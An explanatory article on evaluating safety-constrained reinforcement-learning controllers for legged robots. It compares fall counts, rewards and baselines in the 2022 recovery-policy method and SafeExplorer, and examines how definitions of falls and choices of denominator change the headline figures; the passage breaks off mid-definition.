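# Evaluating safety-constrained robot controllers: fall rates, reward comparisons and fair baselines

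## Robot controllers with safety constraints, and what an evaluation must measure

A legged robot needs a controller, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can derive this rule from the robot's physics or have a computer find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Learned controllers now cross stairs and snow-covered slopes, but they also fall, and a fall can wreck an expensive machine. Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers with explicit protection against such failures. Researchers often report "fewer falls at equal reward". How much that result means depends on how they measured falls and reward, and on which other controllers they compared against.

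### Learning to walk by trial and error

The learned rule is called the policy, usually a neural network and written π. At every control step, the policy receives the robot's state and returns an action. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used a typical set-up to train policies for seven different legged robots. The state includes the commanded velocity, the body's tilt and turning rate, and each joint's position and velocity. The action is a set of twelve target joint angles, which a simpler controller converts into motor torques 4,000 times a second.

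After each step the robot receives a task reward, a number that scores how well it is doing the task. Kim and colleagues subtract points for the squared difference between commanded and actual velocity, for the torque the motors apply, and for jerky commands. An episode is one run, from a starting pose until the robot falls or reaches a time limit. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a method for training walking robots with fewer falls, sets that limit at 1,000 steps. The return is the sum of the task rewards over an episode, and training adjusts the network to increase the average return.

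A policy learns which actions are good by trying them. It assigns probabilities to actions, the robot samples from those probabilities, and the training algorithm makes actions that did better than expected more likely. At first the actions are close to random, so a legged robot soon falls. Further training does not always remove the danger, because the behaviour that earns the most reward may be close to a fall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rewarded a quadruped for a "catwalk" gait, with its left and right feet close together. The robot's base of support narrowed as it got better at this task.

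Falls during training matter little in a simulator, because a fall only requires a reset. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a quadruped for flat ground in one hour and for stairs and high obstacles in ten, using a single graphics processor that simulated many copies of the robot in parallel. Kim and colleagues therefore set safe exploration aside as unimportant for a robot that trains in simulation. On hardware, a fall can break the robot or injure a bystander, and someone has to stand the robot up again. Yang and colleagues left most of their comparison methods out of the hardware tests because those methods could not collect ten episodes without a fall, the number needed for a single policy update.

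Training in simulation postpones some of the risk. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that no simulator exactly matches the real robot and the real ground, so a policy that looked safe in simulation may make joints collide or demand too much torque outdoors. Some teams therefore fine-tune on the physical robot, where training falls are expensive again. Even so, researchers often study training falls in simulation, using simulated falls as a stand-in for expensive real ones. Daneshmand and colleagues ran all their experiments this way, and they say explicitly that fewer simulated falls do not guarantee safety in the real world.

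### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the set-up above. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function C, which charges a number for each violation, and a limit h on the total. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, the problem is to

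maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ) ] ≤ h.

E is the average over the episodes that policy π produces, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ is just below 1, so each step counts slightly less than the one before it. A policy is feasible if it keeps J_C at or below h, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest J_R.

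Suppose that C is 1 at the step where the robot falls and 0 everywhere else, that h allows 0.05 falls per episode, and that γ is 1, so there is no discounting. Since a fall ends the episode, C sums to either 0 or 1 over each episode, and J_C is the share of episodes that end in a fall. The limit therefore allows falls in up to 5% of episodes. Suppose also that a fast policy has a return of 1,000 and falls in 8% of its episodes, a moderate one has a return of 900 and falls in 3%, and a cautious one has a return of 850 and falls in 1%. The fast policy is infeasible because it exceeds the limit. Of the other two, the moderate policy is preferred because it has the higher return, and the constrained problem does not reward safety beyond the limit. Daneshmand and colleagues reject this formulation for robots because they want falls to be as rare as possible, and a limit treats the first few as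 acceptable.

Discounting makes a cost limit harder to interpret. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 300 adds only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, to the discounted cost, so a robot that fell at step 300 of every episode would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.05. Kim and colleagues start from the probability D of a violation at any one step and divide it by 1 − γ to get a discounted limit. Under their conversion, a limit of 0.05 corresponds to one violation in 2,000 steps. This reading is sensible for violations that can recur within an episode, such as a joint turning too far, but awkward for a fall, which ends the episode. A cost limit therefore needs its unit stated, and for falls the undiscounted count per episode is the easiest to interpret.

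Setting a limit does not ensure that the trained policy meets it. Daneshmand and colleagues ran Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm for training under such limits, on a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped, with a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.05. The cost settled at 0.96 per episode, so nearly every episode ended in a fall.

### Ways of adding safety

Kim and colleagues sort existing methods by whether they change how training updates the policy or intervene while the robot explores. If only the update changes, the robot still carries out the commands of its half-trained policy, and it will fall a number of times before it learns to avoid falling. An intervention can prevent falls from the first episode onward, but the behaviour that researchers record then comes partly from the intervention rather than the policy they are training.

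The simplest change is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every fall and train as usual, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If it is small, the robot can earn more reward overall by falling now and then, and if it is very large, the robot may do best by hardly moving. Yang and colleagues tried this approach as one of their comparisons and reported that finding a good value took significant effort.

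A constrained solver takes the limit h as input and works out the trade-off itself. PPO-Lagrangian, which extends the widely used training algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), maximises J_R − λ(J_C − h) with an adjustable weight λ. After each round, it adds η(J_C − h) to λ, where η is a small step size, and keeps λ from dropping below zero. If 30% of episodes end in a fall and the limit is 5%, λ grows by 0.25η. λ shrinks once the fall rate drops below the limit. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls λ a learned price of violation and warns that the policy can break the limit while λ is still adjusting. λ can also overshoot and oscillate.

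*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which at each update looks for the best new policy within a small distance of the current one and accepts only candidates whose estimated cost stays within the limit. A theorem guarantees that after an exact update, J_C is at most h + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted size of the policy change and ε is the largest shift in expected cost, over all states, that one step of the new policy's actions can cause. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so for a cost that cannot exceed 1 per episode, the bound rules nothing out once ε passes 0.0007. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update that the theorem covers, so the result on the Go1 does not contradict the theorem.

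Chane-Sane and colleagues replace the cost budget with constraints as terminations, a method in which a violation reduces all the reward the robot can still earn in the episode. Larger violations have higher termination probabilities, and a probability of 0.25 reduces later reward to three quarters of its normal value. The simulated robot keeps going after a violation, so it can learn to get back within the limits.

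Of the methods that intervene, the recovery policy is the most like a human spotter. It is a separate controller used only to steady the robot, and it takes over from the learner policy, the one being trained for the task, whenever the robot enters a trigger region of states close to a fall. For one of the robots Yang and colleagues used, this region included any body height below 0.4 metres and any sideways or forward tilt beyond about 15 degrees. They counted a fall at a height of 0.1 metres, so the recovery policy could take over well before then. Daneshmand and colleagues found that sufficiently bad recovery controllers were worse than none, producing about three times as many falls as plain PPO on one simulated walker.

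At each step, an action filter checks the command before the motors receive it and, if it is unsafe, replaces it for that step with the nearest command that satisfies the constraints. Wang and colleagues place such a layer between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot, where it solves a small optimisation problem to follow the policy's joint targets as closely as the torque and joint limits allow. The protection depends on the accuracy of the layer's model of the robot and covers only the quantities in the constraints, so torque limits protect the motors but do not prevent falls.

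### Three questions that evaluations mix

An evaluation of any of these methods must measure how many falls occur during training, how often the finished policy falls, and how much the safety constraints reduce task performance. Bista reports that the developers of Safety Gym, a 2019 suite of simulated test tasks, recommended similar measures: final task performance, final constraint satisfaction, and safety regret, which is roughly the violations accumulated during training.

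The number of training falls includes the falls of every version of the policy, from the first near-random one to the last. Yang and colleagues want the safety constraints to hold throughout training, which is the right requirement for learning on a physical robot. The count matters little in practice if the policy will only be trained in a simulator.

A separate test measures how often the finished policy falls. The researchers stop the learning, run the fixed policy for many new episodes and report a fall rate, such as falls per episode. If there is a recovery policy, the team can leave it on or switch it off during the test. With it on, the test measures both controllers together, and the return is a mixed-policy return. With it off, in a recovery-disabled evaluation, the test measures what the learner policy can do alone. Daneshmand and colleagues report both kinds of figure, though they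 intend the recovery policy to stay active in use. Both tests are valid, but the choice should match the system that will be deployed.

Measuring how much a safety constraint reduces performance requires a baseline. This is usually an unconstrained policy trained on task reward alone, with the same robot and the same amount of training. The comparison must use task reward for every method. If one method's return includes a deduction for falls and the other's does not, the difference between the returns reflects both safety and task performance.

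A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A team trains three controllers for the same simulated quadruped, each for 10,000 episodes. It then freezes the policies and tests each one alone for 1,000 episodes.

| Training method | Falls in training | Falls in the test | Mean return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Recovery policy during training | 60 | 400 | 700 |
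| Heavy penalty for falling | 1,200 | 0 | 150 |

Suppose the recovery-trained controller earned a return of 980 while its recovery policy was allowed to step in. The team could truthfully report 50 times fewer falls than the unconstrained baseline at 98% of its return. Without the recovery policy, the same controller falls in 40% of its episodes, 20 times as often as the baseline. The penalised controller never falls in the test because it barely walks, and it fell 1,200 times during training. A company that trains in simulation and ships the policy without a backup should take the controller trained on task reward alone, since its 3,000 training falls damage no hardware. A laboratory that trains on its only robot and keeps the recovery policy running afterwards has good reason to prefer the recovery-trained controller.

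## Two experiments that report fewer falls at equal or better reward

Yang and colleagues (2022) and Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) each trained a learner policy with a recovery policy ready to keep the robot from falling, and both teams reported fewer falls at equal or better reward. The 2022 headline result is an average over comparisons with several rival methods, most of which had some safety measure of their own, while the 2026 headline result compares SafeExplorer with plain PPO, which has none.

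### The 2022 method: looking ahead before handing back control

In the 2022 work from Google Research, Yang and colleagues point out a flaw in the simplest way to use a recovery policy, which is to return control to the learner as soon as the robot leaves the trigger region. The robot is still close to the region at that point, so the learner's next few actions may take it straight back in. Control then switches back and forth between the two policies, and the learner gets little uninterrupted practice.

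Their remedy is a look-ahead. While the recovery policy is in control, a simplified model of the robot predicts the next w steps as if the learner had already taken over. The recovery policy acts at step t in either of two cases:

- the state sₜ is in the trigger region; or
- the recovery policy acted at step t − 1, and at least one of the w predicted states after sₜ is in the trigger region.

Otherwise the learner acts. Suppose the robot tips 17 degrees sideways, past the limit of about 15, and the recovery policy brings it back to 14. Under the simple rule, the learner would regain control at once. With w at 10, the default in simulation, the model predicts where the learner's actions would take the robot over the next 0.16 seconds. If the prediction includes a tilt of 16 degrees, the recovery policy stays in control. This check applies only while the recovery policy is in control, so a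 learner that is already acting can explore right up to the edge of the trigger region.

The predictions come from a centroidal dynamics model, which describes the robot by twelve numbers that give the position and orientation of its body and how fast each is changing. Because the model is approximate, the team also proved a theorem that bounds how much further the robot may stray from a target trajectory than it would with a perfect model. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The theorem assumes linear dynamics, which a walking robot has only approximately and over very short times. It also doesn't limit the number of falls, so the safety claim rests on the fall counts.

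The learner has to improve at the task even though another controller sometimes acts for it. At every step under the recovery policy, Yang and colleagues recorded the action the learner had proposed and subtracted 1 from the reward. The recovery policy thus becomes part of the learner's environment, and the learner gets more reward if it stays out of the trigger region. The team does not say whether the reported rewards include this deduction.

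### Four tasks and four comparison methods

The simulated robot was a Unitree Laikago, a 24-kilogram quadruped with twelve motorised joints. Its policy network set features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency and the timing between legs, and a conventional controller turned these into motor torques 250 times a second. That controller used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion using a model of the robot. Yang and colleagues gave every comparison method the same two-level structure, so none of them had to learn to balance by commanding the joints directly.

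They set four tasks and reported how often the robot fell during training in three of them, as a share of 13,600 training episodes.

| Task | What earns reward | Episodes with a fall, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | Walking with little energy | No share given |
| Catwalk | Placing left and right feet close together | 2.46% |
| Two-leg balance | Holding the body at 0.45 metres on two diagonally opposite feet | 7.19% |
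| Pacing | Matching a target speed while the legs on each side move together | 9.50% |

Pacing had the highest share, even though the robot has more support when pacing than on two legs. The team attributes this to the recovery policy's different gait, which forced a sudden change of rhythm at each takeover and made the robot wobble. A recovery policy can therefore cause some instability itself if its movements fit badly with the learner's.

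In three of the tasks, falls also affect the reward directly. The catwalk reward at each step is e − (front gap)² − (rear gap)², where the gaps are the sideways distances between the left and right feet and e is a bonus for still being upright. Two-leg balance and pacing include the same kind of bonus. A fall ends the episode, so the robot loses e for every remaining step. A method with fewer falls therefore tends to earn more reward even if its gait is no better, which means that fewer falls and better reward are not two independent successes.

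The team compared its method with four others. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, trained on task reward alone and served as the unconstrained baseline. TRPO with a negative penalty subtracted 1 from the reward when the robot fell. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first improves the reward, then moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the cost limit. Yang and colleagues considered it the state of the art among constrained solvers at the time.

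Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, was the comparison method most similar to Yang and colleagues' own. It also switches between a learner and a recovery policy, but it uses a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk of a future failure. The recovery policy takes over when the estimate passes a threshold. Developers pretrain the critic on data from a policy that fails as often as possible. Yang and colleagues argue that such a critic estimates risk poorly for a learner practising a useful task, and that in their tests it triggered the recovery policy far too readily. Both their version of Recovery RL and their own method had a pretrained recovery policy. The other three comparison methods had none, so comparing them with Yang and colleagues' method mixes the benefit of a recovery policy with the benefit of the new switching rule.

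### The average behind the 48.6%

According to the abstract, the new method had 48.6% fewer falls on average in simulation than the baseline methods, with comparable or better rewards. Yang and colleagues ran each method five times on each task and plotted total falls against final reward. They report that the new method had the fewest falls in all four tasks.

They do not explain how they calculated the average. It could be the mean of sixteen percentages, one for each baseline on each task, or a single percentage calculated from the total falls. It might leave out TRPO, which ignores safety by design. They also do not define how close two rewards must be to count as comparable.

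The choice of average can change the result a great deal. Suppose one baseline falls 2,000 times, another falls 400 times, and a new method falls 300 times. The new method reduces falls by 85% against the first baseline and 25% against the second, which gives a mean reduction of 55%. Measured against the baselines' average of 1,200 falls, the reduction is 75%. Both averages are arithmetically correct, but only the 25% figure measures how much the new method improves on the best available alternative.

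The plots would allow a rough reconstruction at best. The only baseline with exact counts is Recovery RL in the catwalk, where the team varied its own method's settings one at a time.

### The catwalk in detail

| Catwalk setting | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward | Fewer falls than Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 | – |
| No look-ahead (w = 0) | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 | 9% |
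| w = 5 | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 | 9% |
| w = 10, the default | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 | 44% |
| w = 15 | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 | 50% |
| w = 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 | 66% |
| w = 10, stricter trigger region | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 | 48% |
| w = 10, strictest trigger region | 275 | 246,651 | 677 | 54% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the counts. The team reports a fall rate of 2.46% for the default on the catwalk. The default's 335 falls are 2.46% of 13,600, so a single run appears to have had 13,600 episodes.

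The look-ahead accounts for most of the reduction in falls. Without it, the robot fell 551 times, only 9% fewer than under Recovery RL. Looking ahead five steps made almost no difference, but falls dropped sharply at ten steps and kept dropping up to twenty. The gain in reward has a different source, since the new method earned 1,517 even without the look-ahead, against 894 for Recovery RL. It also called on the recovery policy less than a quarter as often, which gave its learner much more time in control. The team attributes the faster learning to this extra time.

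A longer look-ahead also has a drawback, because the recovery policy keeps control for longer. When w increased from 10 to 20, use of the recovery policy rose by 67% and the reward fell from 1,575 to 1,433. That drop is small compared with the variation between runs, reported as ±307 for w = 20. On these numbers, w = 20 looks like a good trade-off for anyone who cares mainly about falls.

Enlarging the trigger region was a much worse way to reduce falls. The default region included any sideways speed above 0.5 metres per second or sideways tilting rate above 0.5 radians per second. Yang and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.375 and then to 0.25, so that the recovery policy took over earlier. The strictest version cut falls by only another 18%, from 335 to 275, while use of the recovery policy more than doubled and the reward dropped to 677, below that of Recovery RL. With this trigger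 region, they could still have claimed 54% fewer falls than Recovery RL, but not comparable reward.

### Hardware runs and the 115 minutes

For the physical tests, the team used a Unitree A1, a lighter quadruped weighing 12.7 kilograms. They replaced the learned recovery policy with a tuned MPC controller because it worked better on the real robot. The look-ahead took too much computation, so they set w to 0 and let each recovery last one second. The hardware tests therefore did not use the look-ahead, which accounted for most of the reduction in falls in the simulated catwalk.

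The robot learned the efficient gait and the catwalk from scratch, without falling in 45 minutes of data collection for the efficient gait or 29 minutes for the catwalk. The efficient gait used 34% less energy than the robot's standard trot. In the catwalk, its left and right feet were 9 centimetres apart, 40.9% closer than normal. Two-leg balance was harder, and the team began with a policy it had already trained in simulation. The robot fell fewer than five times in 28 minutes. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a post on Google's research blog, gives the number as four.

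Those fall counts also reflect how often the recovery policy was in control. In the efficient gait, recovery use dropped from 20% of steps to nearly zero, so the learner soon walked on its own. In two-leg balance, it dropped only from about 82.5% to 67.5%. The learner was therefore in control for between five and nine of the 28 minutes, and the low fall count is mostly due to the recovery policy.

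In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time, but the three periods of data collection add up to 102 minutes. Their project page gives a data collection time and a total hardware time for each task, both excluding battery changes. Data collection time covers only the steps used for training, while total hardware time also includes the robot's walks back to its starting position.

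| Task on the A1 | Data collection | Total hardware time | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 94 min | 0 |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 87 min | 0 |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 115 min | Fewer than 5 |
| All three | 102 min | 296 min | Fewer than 5 |

The 115 minutes are thus the total hardware time for two-leg balance alone, the only task with any falls. The four falls amount to 8.6 per hour of data collection in that task, 2.1 per hour of its total hardware time, or 0.8 per hour of hardware time across all three tasks. The abstract reads as if the 115 minutes covered the whole project, which would put the project's fall rate at 2.1 per hour instead of 0.8. That figure also understates the rate while the robot was practising balancing, which was 8.6 per hour.

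No comparison method went through a full training run on the A1, but the team used Recovery RL to collect the 4,000 steps of data for one catwalk policy update. The recovery policy was in control for 75.6% of those steps, compared with 6.8% under the new method, which is good evidence that the new switching rule interferes less at the start of training. The robot did not fall under either method, so the comparison gives no evidence that the new rule prevents more falls on hardware.

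The team based the trigger region's initial limits on a theory of when a pushed robot can still regain its balance, then adjusted them on the A1 itself while a random policy drove it. They don't report how many times the robot fell during this adjustment. They also show failures in two-leg balance with a looser trigger region, where the recovery controller took over too late to spread the feet.

### SafeExplorer: leaving recovery steps out of the gradient

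SafeExplorer keeps the division between a learner and a recovery policy but changes how the learner trains on episodes in which both acted. PPO and TRPO estimate policy updates from actions that the policy itself took. Once a recovery policy takes over, some of the recorded actions are no longer the learner's. Suppose the learner proposes a step to the left, but the recovery policy steps right and the robot stays up. If the training data pair the learner's proposal with that outcome, the update may encourage the step to the left. Daneshmand and colleagues identify this bias in earlier work, including the 2022 method.

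Statisticians usually correct for data from another source by reweighting it. Each action's weight is its probability under the learner divided by its probability under the controller that took it. This weight can't be computed if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because the policy then has no probability density to divide by. MPC controllers choose actions this way, and so did the recovery policies in the SafeExplorer experiments.

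The alternative is to leave the recovery steps out. The probability of a whole episode τ is a product of the starting state's probability, the probability of each action, and the probability of each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Training changes only the learner's parameters θ, so when one differentiates the sum with respect to θ, every term for a recovery action disappears. What remains is

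∇J_mix(θ) = E[ ( Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ) · r(τ) ],

where the sum runs only over steps at which the learner acted. J_mix is the mixed-policy return and r(τ) is the return of the whole episode. If the recovery policy controls steps 41 to 60 of a 100-step episode, the update adjusts the probabilities of the learner's 80 actions and ignores the other 20. The outcome of the rescue still counts, because it affects r(τ). The learner's action at step 40 can thus take some blame for making the rescue necessary.

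Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this estimate of the gradient of the mixed-policy return is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The proof does not cover the whole practical algorithm, which uses PPO's approximations and adds two parts.

PPO's critic is the network that estimates future return from a state. When a recovery succeeds after k steps, SafeExplorer sets the value of the state that triggered it to γᵏ times the critic's value for the state where the learner resumes. A recovery on the Go1 lasted about 20 steps, and with γ = 0.99, γ²⁰ is about 0.82, so the triggering state's value is roughly 18% lower than that of the state where the learner resumes. If the recovery fails, the triggering state's value is only the discounted reward of the final step.

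The other part, imitation, adds a term to the training objective that makes the learner more likely to choose the recovery policy's actions in the same states. This term uses only successful recoveries, so the learner does not copy actions that ended in a fall.

The team removed these parts one at a time, and the results on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, show how much the parts depend on each other. A version that kept the recovery steps in the gradient, as earlier methods had, earned a reward of 1,364 with 4,505 falls. Leaving those steps out, without either of the other parts, lowered the reward to 222 and raised falls to 50,011. The complete method earned 2,698 with 866 falls. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement, but it needed the corrected gradient. In a separate test with imitation and an ordinary critic, putting the recovery steps back in the gradient cut the reward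 from 2,866 to 395. The unbiased gradient is the paper's main theoretical contribution, but it does not explain the reduction in falls by itself.

SafeExplorer's trigger region also changes as training goes on. For the Go1, the team measures distance from a normal standing pose as

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²),

with body height z in metres and the two tilt angles in radians. The recovery policy takes over when D exceeds a radius d, and it hands control back as soon as D is within d again, with no look-ahead. The radius grows steadily from 0.05 to about 0.20. At normal height, this allows a tilt of about 3 degrees at the start and 11 degrees at the end. The learner therefore begins on a short lead and gets more freedom as it improves.

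### SafeExplorer against plain PPO

Daneshmand and colleagues tested three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints that moves only in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs and eight joints; and the Unitree Go1, which has twelve joints. They trained each method with ten seeds per robot, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on the Go1. The Go1 training is equivalent to about 44 hours of continuous robot time, far more than the 102 minutes of data from the A1.

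Each robot had its own recovery policy, which the team trained beforehand to stand steadily from randomly chosen poses and then froze. The totals below cover the main training run and exclude falls from that earlier stage. The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 15.3 ± 14.7 | 255 (148–491) |
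| Ant | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 866 ± 718 | 43 (27–79) |
| Go1 | 17,458 ± 1,950 | 830 ± 216 | 21 (18–25) |

Even the lower ends of the intervals are large reductions. A 21-fold reduction means 95% fewer falls, while the 48.6% reduction in the 2022 experiment is a factor of about 1.9. This does not make SafeExplorer ten times better than the older method, because its baseline was plain PPO, which had no recovery policy, no penalty designed to discourage falls, and no MPC layer like the one that steadied the Laikago. The comparison with plain PPO is a good measure of how dangerous unprotected learning was on these robots, but a weak test of SafeExplorer against other safety methods. The team also ran constrained solvers and its own simplified versions, or ports, of two older recovery methods, Recovery RL and the 2022 method.

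The reward comparison also differs by robot. On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer earned 3,855 ± 958. PPO earned 3,277 ± 1,088 in a separate batch of ten runs with the same number of steps, and the team describes the two methods as matched. HalfCheetah is the only robot on which the result is close to "fewer falls at equal reward". On the Go1, SafeExplorer earned 5,509 ± 155, more than any of the methods in the main comparison.

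On Ant, SafeExplorer earned a reward of 2,698 and PPO earned 259. PPO never learned the task, and its robot fell about once every 213 steps throughout training. Part of the 43-fold reduction in falls therefore comes from SafeExplorer having learned to walk at all, and a baseline that could do the task would probably have fallen less often. The reduction is still a real advantage, especially as 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall.

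All these SafeExplorer rewards are mixed-policy returns. When Daneshmand and colleagues switched the recovery policy off on the Go1, the learner earned less and fell 0.39 times per episode.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the trigger region. In a separate Go1 test, the team let the radius grow so wide that the recovery policy almost never acted, and the reduction in falls shrank from a factor of 21 to 1.6. A fourth robot, the simulated two-legged Walker2D, gave a more modest result even after the team had redesigned its trigger region. Falls dropped from 37,954 to 9,634, a factor of 3.9, but the reward also dropped by 25%, from 848 to 636. The team reports this experiment in an appendix, outside the main comparison, and acknowledges the loss of reward.

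## Counting falls and other violations

The 48.6% reduction in falls from 2022 and SafeExplorer's 21-fold reduction on the Go1 are based on different definitions of a fall and different ways of counting. Researchers write a failure test, such as a minimum body height, and the simulator ends the episode as soon as the robot fails it. The number of falls is the number of episodes that end this way. Daneshmand and colleagues state that an episode cut off by the time limit is not a fall. Otherwise, a robot that walked perfectly for all 1,000 steps would be counted as having fallen.

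### Failure tests

Yang and colleagues counted a fall only when the Laikago's body height dropped below 0.1 metres, by which point the robot had collapsed almost completely. Daneshmand and colleagues ended a Go1 episode if the body height left the range from 0.22 to 0.65 metres, or if the robot rolled (tilted sideways) or pitched (tilted forward or back) by more than 60 degrees. The Go1 normally stands at about 0.3 metres, so sinking by 8 centimetres or leaping to more than twice its standing height counted as a fall.

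Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, define a fall differently for a simulated lunar quadruped with an arm. They count a fall when the robot's roll or pitch exceeds 90 degrees, whatever its height. They count contact on any part other than the feet as a separate violation.

Applied to one imaginary robot about the size of a Go1, the three tests disagree on every position below.

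| Position of the robot | Height below 0.1 m | SafeExplorer's Go1 test | Tilt above 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level crouch, body at 0.20 m | No fall | Fall | No fall |
| Tilted 70° sideways, body at 0.25 m | No fall | Fall | No fall |
| Flat on its belly, body at 0.08 m | Fall | Fall | No fall |
| On its back, body at 0.12 m | No fall | Fall | Fall |

A stricter test raises the count for every method, but not necessarily in proportion. Suppose a baseline sinks below 0.22 metres 1,000 times and would hit the ground in 900 of those cases. A new method sinks that low 300 times but would hit the ground in only 30, because it usually straightens up again. The baseline has 3.3 times as many falls by the height test but would have 30 times as many collapses. In this example the height test understates the improvement, but it could just as easily overstate it. Nobody can recover the number of collapses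 from the training log, because the simulator resets the robot at 0.22 metres.

The failure test also affects how much a recovery policy can help. SafeExplorer's recovery policy takes over when D, the Go1's distance from a normal standing pose, exceeds a radius that grows from 0.05 to about 0.20 during training. A Go1 that sinks to 0.22 metres without tilting has a D of 0.08. Once the radius passes that value, about a fifth of the way through training, a robot that sinks while level fails the test before the recovery policy can act. The policy can still act before the robot tips over, because a tilt of 60 degrees gives a D of at least 1.05.

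The number of falls depends on how a fall is defined, and HalfCheetah is the clearest example. The standard version of this simulated runner has no failure test, so a robot that flips onto its back continues until the time limit. Daneshmand and colleagues built their own version with a failure test. Without that test, PPO's 3,899 falls and SafeExplorer's 15.3 would both be counted as zero. The 255-fold reduction reflects a real difference in behaviour, but its size depends on where the team set the limits. The test also changes the task, because a robot that flips now loses the reward for the rest of the episode, so rewards from this version are not comparable with published scores on the standard one.

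### Episodes, steps and hours

A fall count is hard to interpret without the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which the falls happened. Suppose two controllers each train for one million steps, with a time limit of 1,000 steps per episode. Controller A always falls at step 100, so it falls 10,000 times in 10,000 episodes. Controller B falls at step 500 in half of its episodes and reaches the time limit in the other half. Its episodes last 750 steps on average, so it falls about 667 times in about 1,333 episodes.

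| Measure | Controller A | Controller B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total falls in one million steps | 10,000 | 667 | 15 |
| Falls per episode | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Falls per 1,000 steps | 10 | 0.67 | 15 |
| Falls per hour, at 100 steps per second | 3,600 | 240 | 15 |

Controller A falls twice as often as B per episode but 15 times as often per step, because its episodes are much shorter. Both ratios are correct, but the ratio of total falls depends on whether the team fixed the number of episodes or the number of steps. If each controller had practised for 10,000 episodes instead of one million steps, A would have fallen 10,000 times and B 5,000 times, a ratio of 2. Yang and colleagues reported falls as a share of training episodes, whereas Daneshmand and colleagues reported totals over a fixed number of steps, so their reductions can't be compared directly.

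Falls per episode measure how likely the robot is to finish a walk of a given length, but the figure for the same controller changes with the time limit. A robot with a constant 1-in-10,000 risk of falling at each step falls in 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes and 18.1% of 2,000-step episodes. Falls per step avoid this problem, but they depend on how often the controller issues commands. One fall in 10,000 steps means a fall every 100 seconds at 100 steps per second, and every 200 seconds at 50 steps per second. Falls per hour are the most useful measure for someone budgeting for repairs.

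Over the roughly 44 hours of Go1 training, plain PPO fell about 390 times an hour, or once every nine seconds. SafeExplorer fell about 19 times an hour, or once every three minutes. Plain PPO had 21 times as many falls as SafeExplorer in total, per step and per hour.

SafeExplorer's advantage is smaller per episode, and the published totals put limits on it. An episode without a fall lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so 16 million steps contain at most 16,000 such episodes, plus one more episode for every fall. SafeExplorer therefore ran between 16,000 and 16,830 episodes and fell in 830 of them, or about 5%. PPO ran between 17,458 and 33,458 episodes and fell in 17,458 of them, or between 52% and 100%. SafeExplorer thus reduced falls per episode by a factor of between 10 and 20, which is still large but could be half the headline figure.

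### Costs and consecutive violations

Papers on constrained solvers usually report costs, which have the same problem with denominators. Episodic cost is the total cost in an episode, averaged over episodes. The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If each fall has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, episodic cost equals falls per episode and the cost rate equals falls per step. Controller A has an episodic cost of 1 and a cost rate of 0.01, while B has 0.5 and 0.00067.

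Episodic cost barely distinguishes between very unsafe controllers, because each episode can include only one fall and the measure therefore cannot exceed 1. With CPO, the Go1 had an episodic cost of 0.96 and fell 37,364 times during training, about once every 430 steps. A robot that fell every 50 steps would have fallen more than eight times as often, but its episodic cost would have been barely higher. The cost rate does separate the two, but it averages over the whole training run, so many early falls keep it high even after the policy has become safe.

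Other violations, such as driving too fast or being in a forbidden area, can continue for many steps without ending the episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that episodic cost and cost rate ignore how such violations are spread over time. They compare two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs. One path stays inside the zone for eight steps in a row, while the other never stays inside for more than three. They consider the long stay worse because a prolonged violation tends to do more harm and teaches the policy less about where the edge of the zone lies.

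Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ, one finds the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, d_τ, and divides it by the episode's length, l_τ. The worst episode in each batch D of training data then gives the batch its value:

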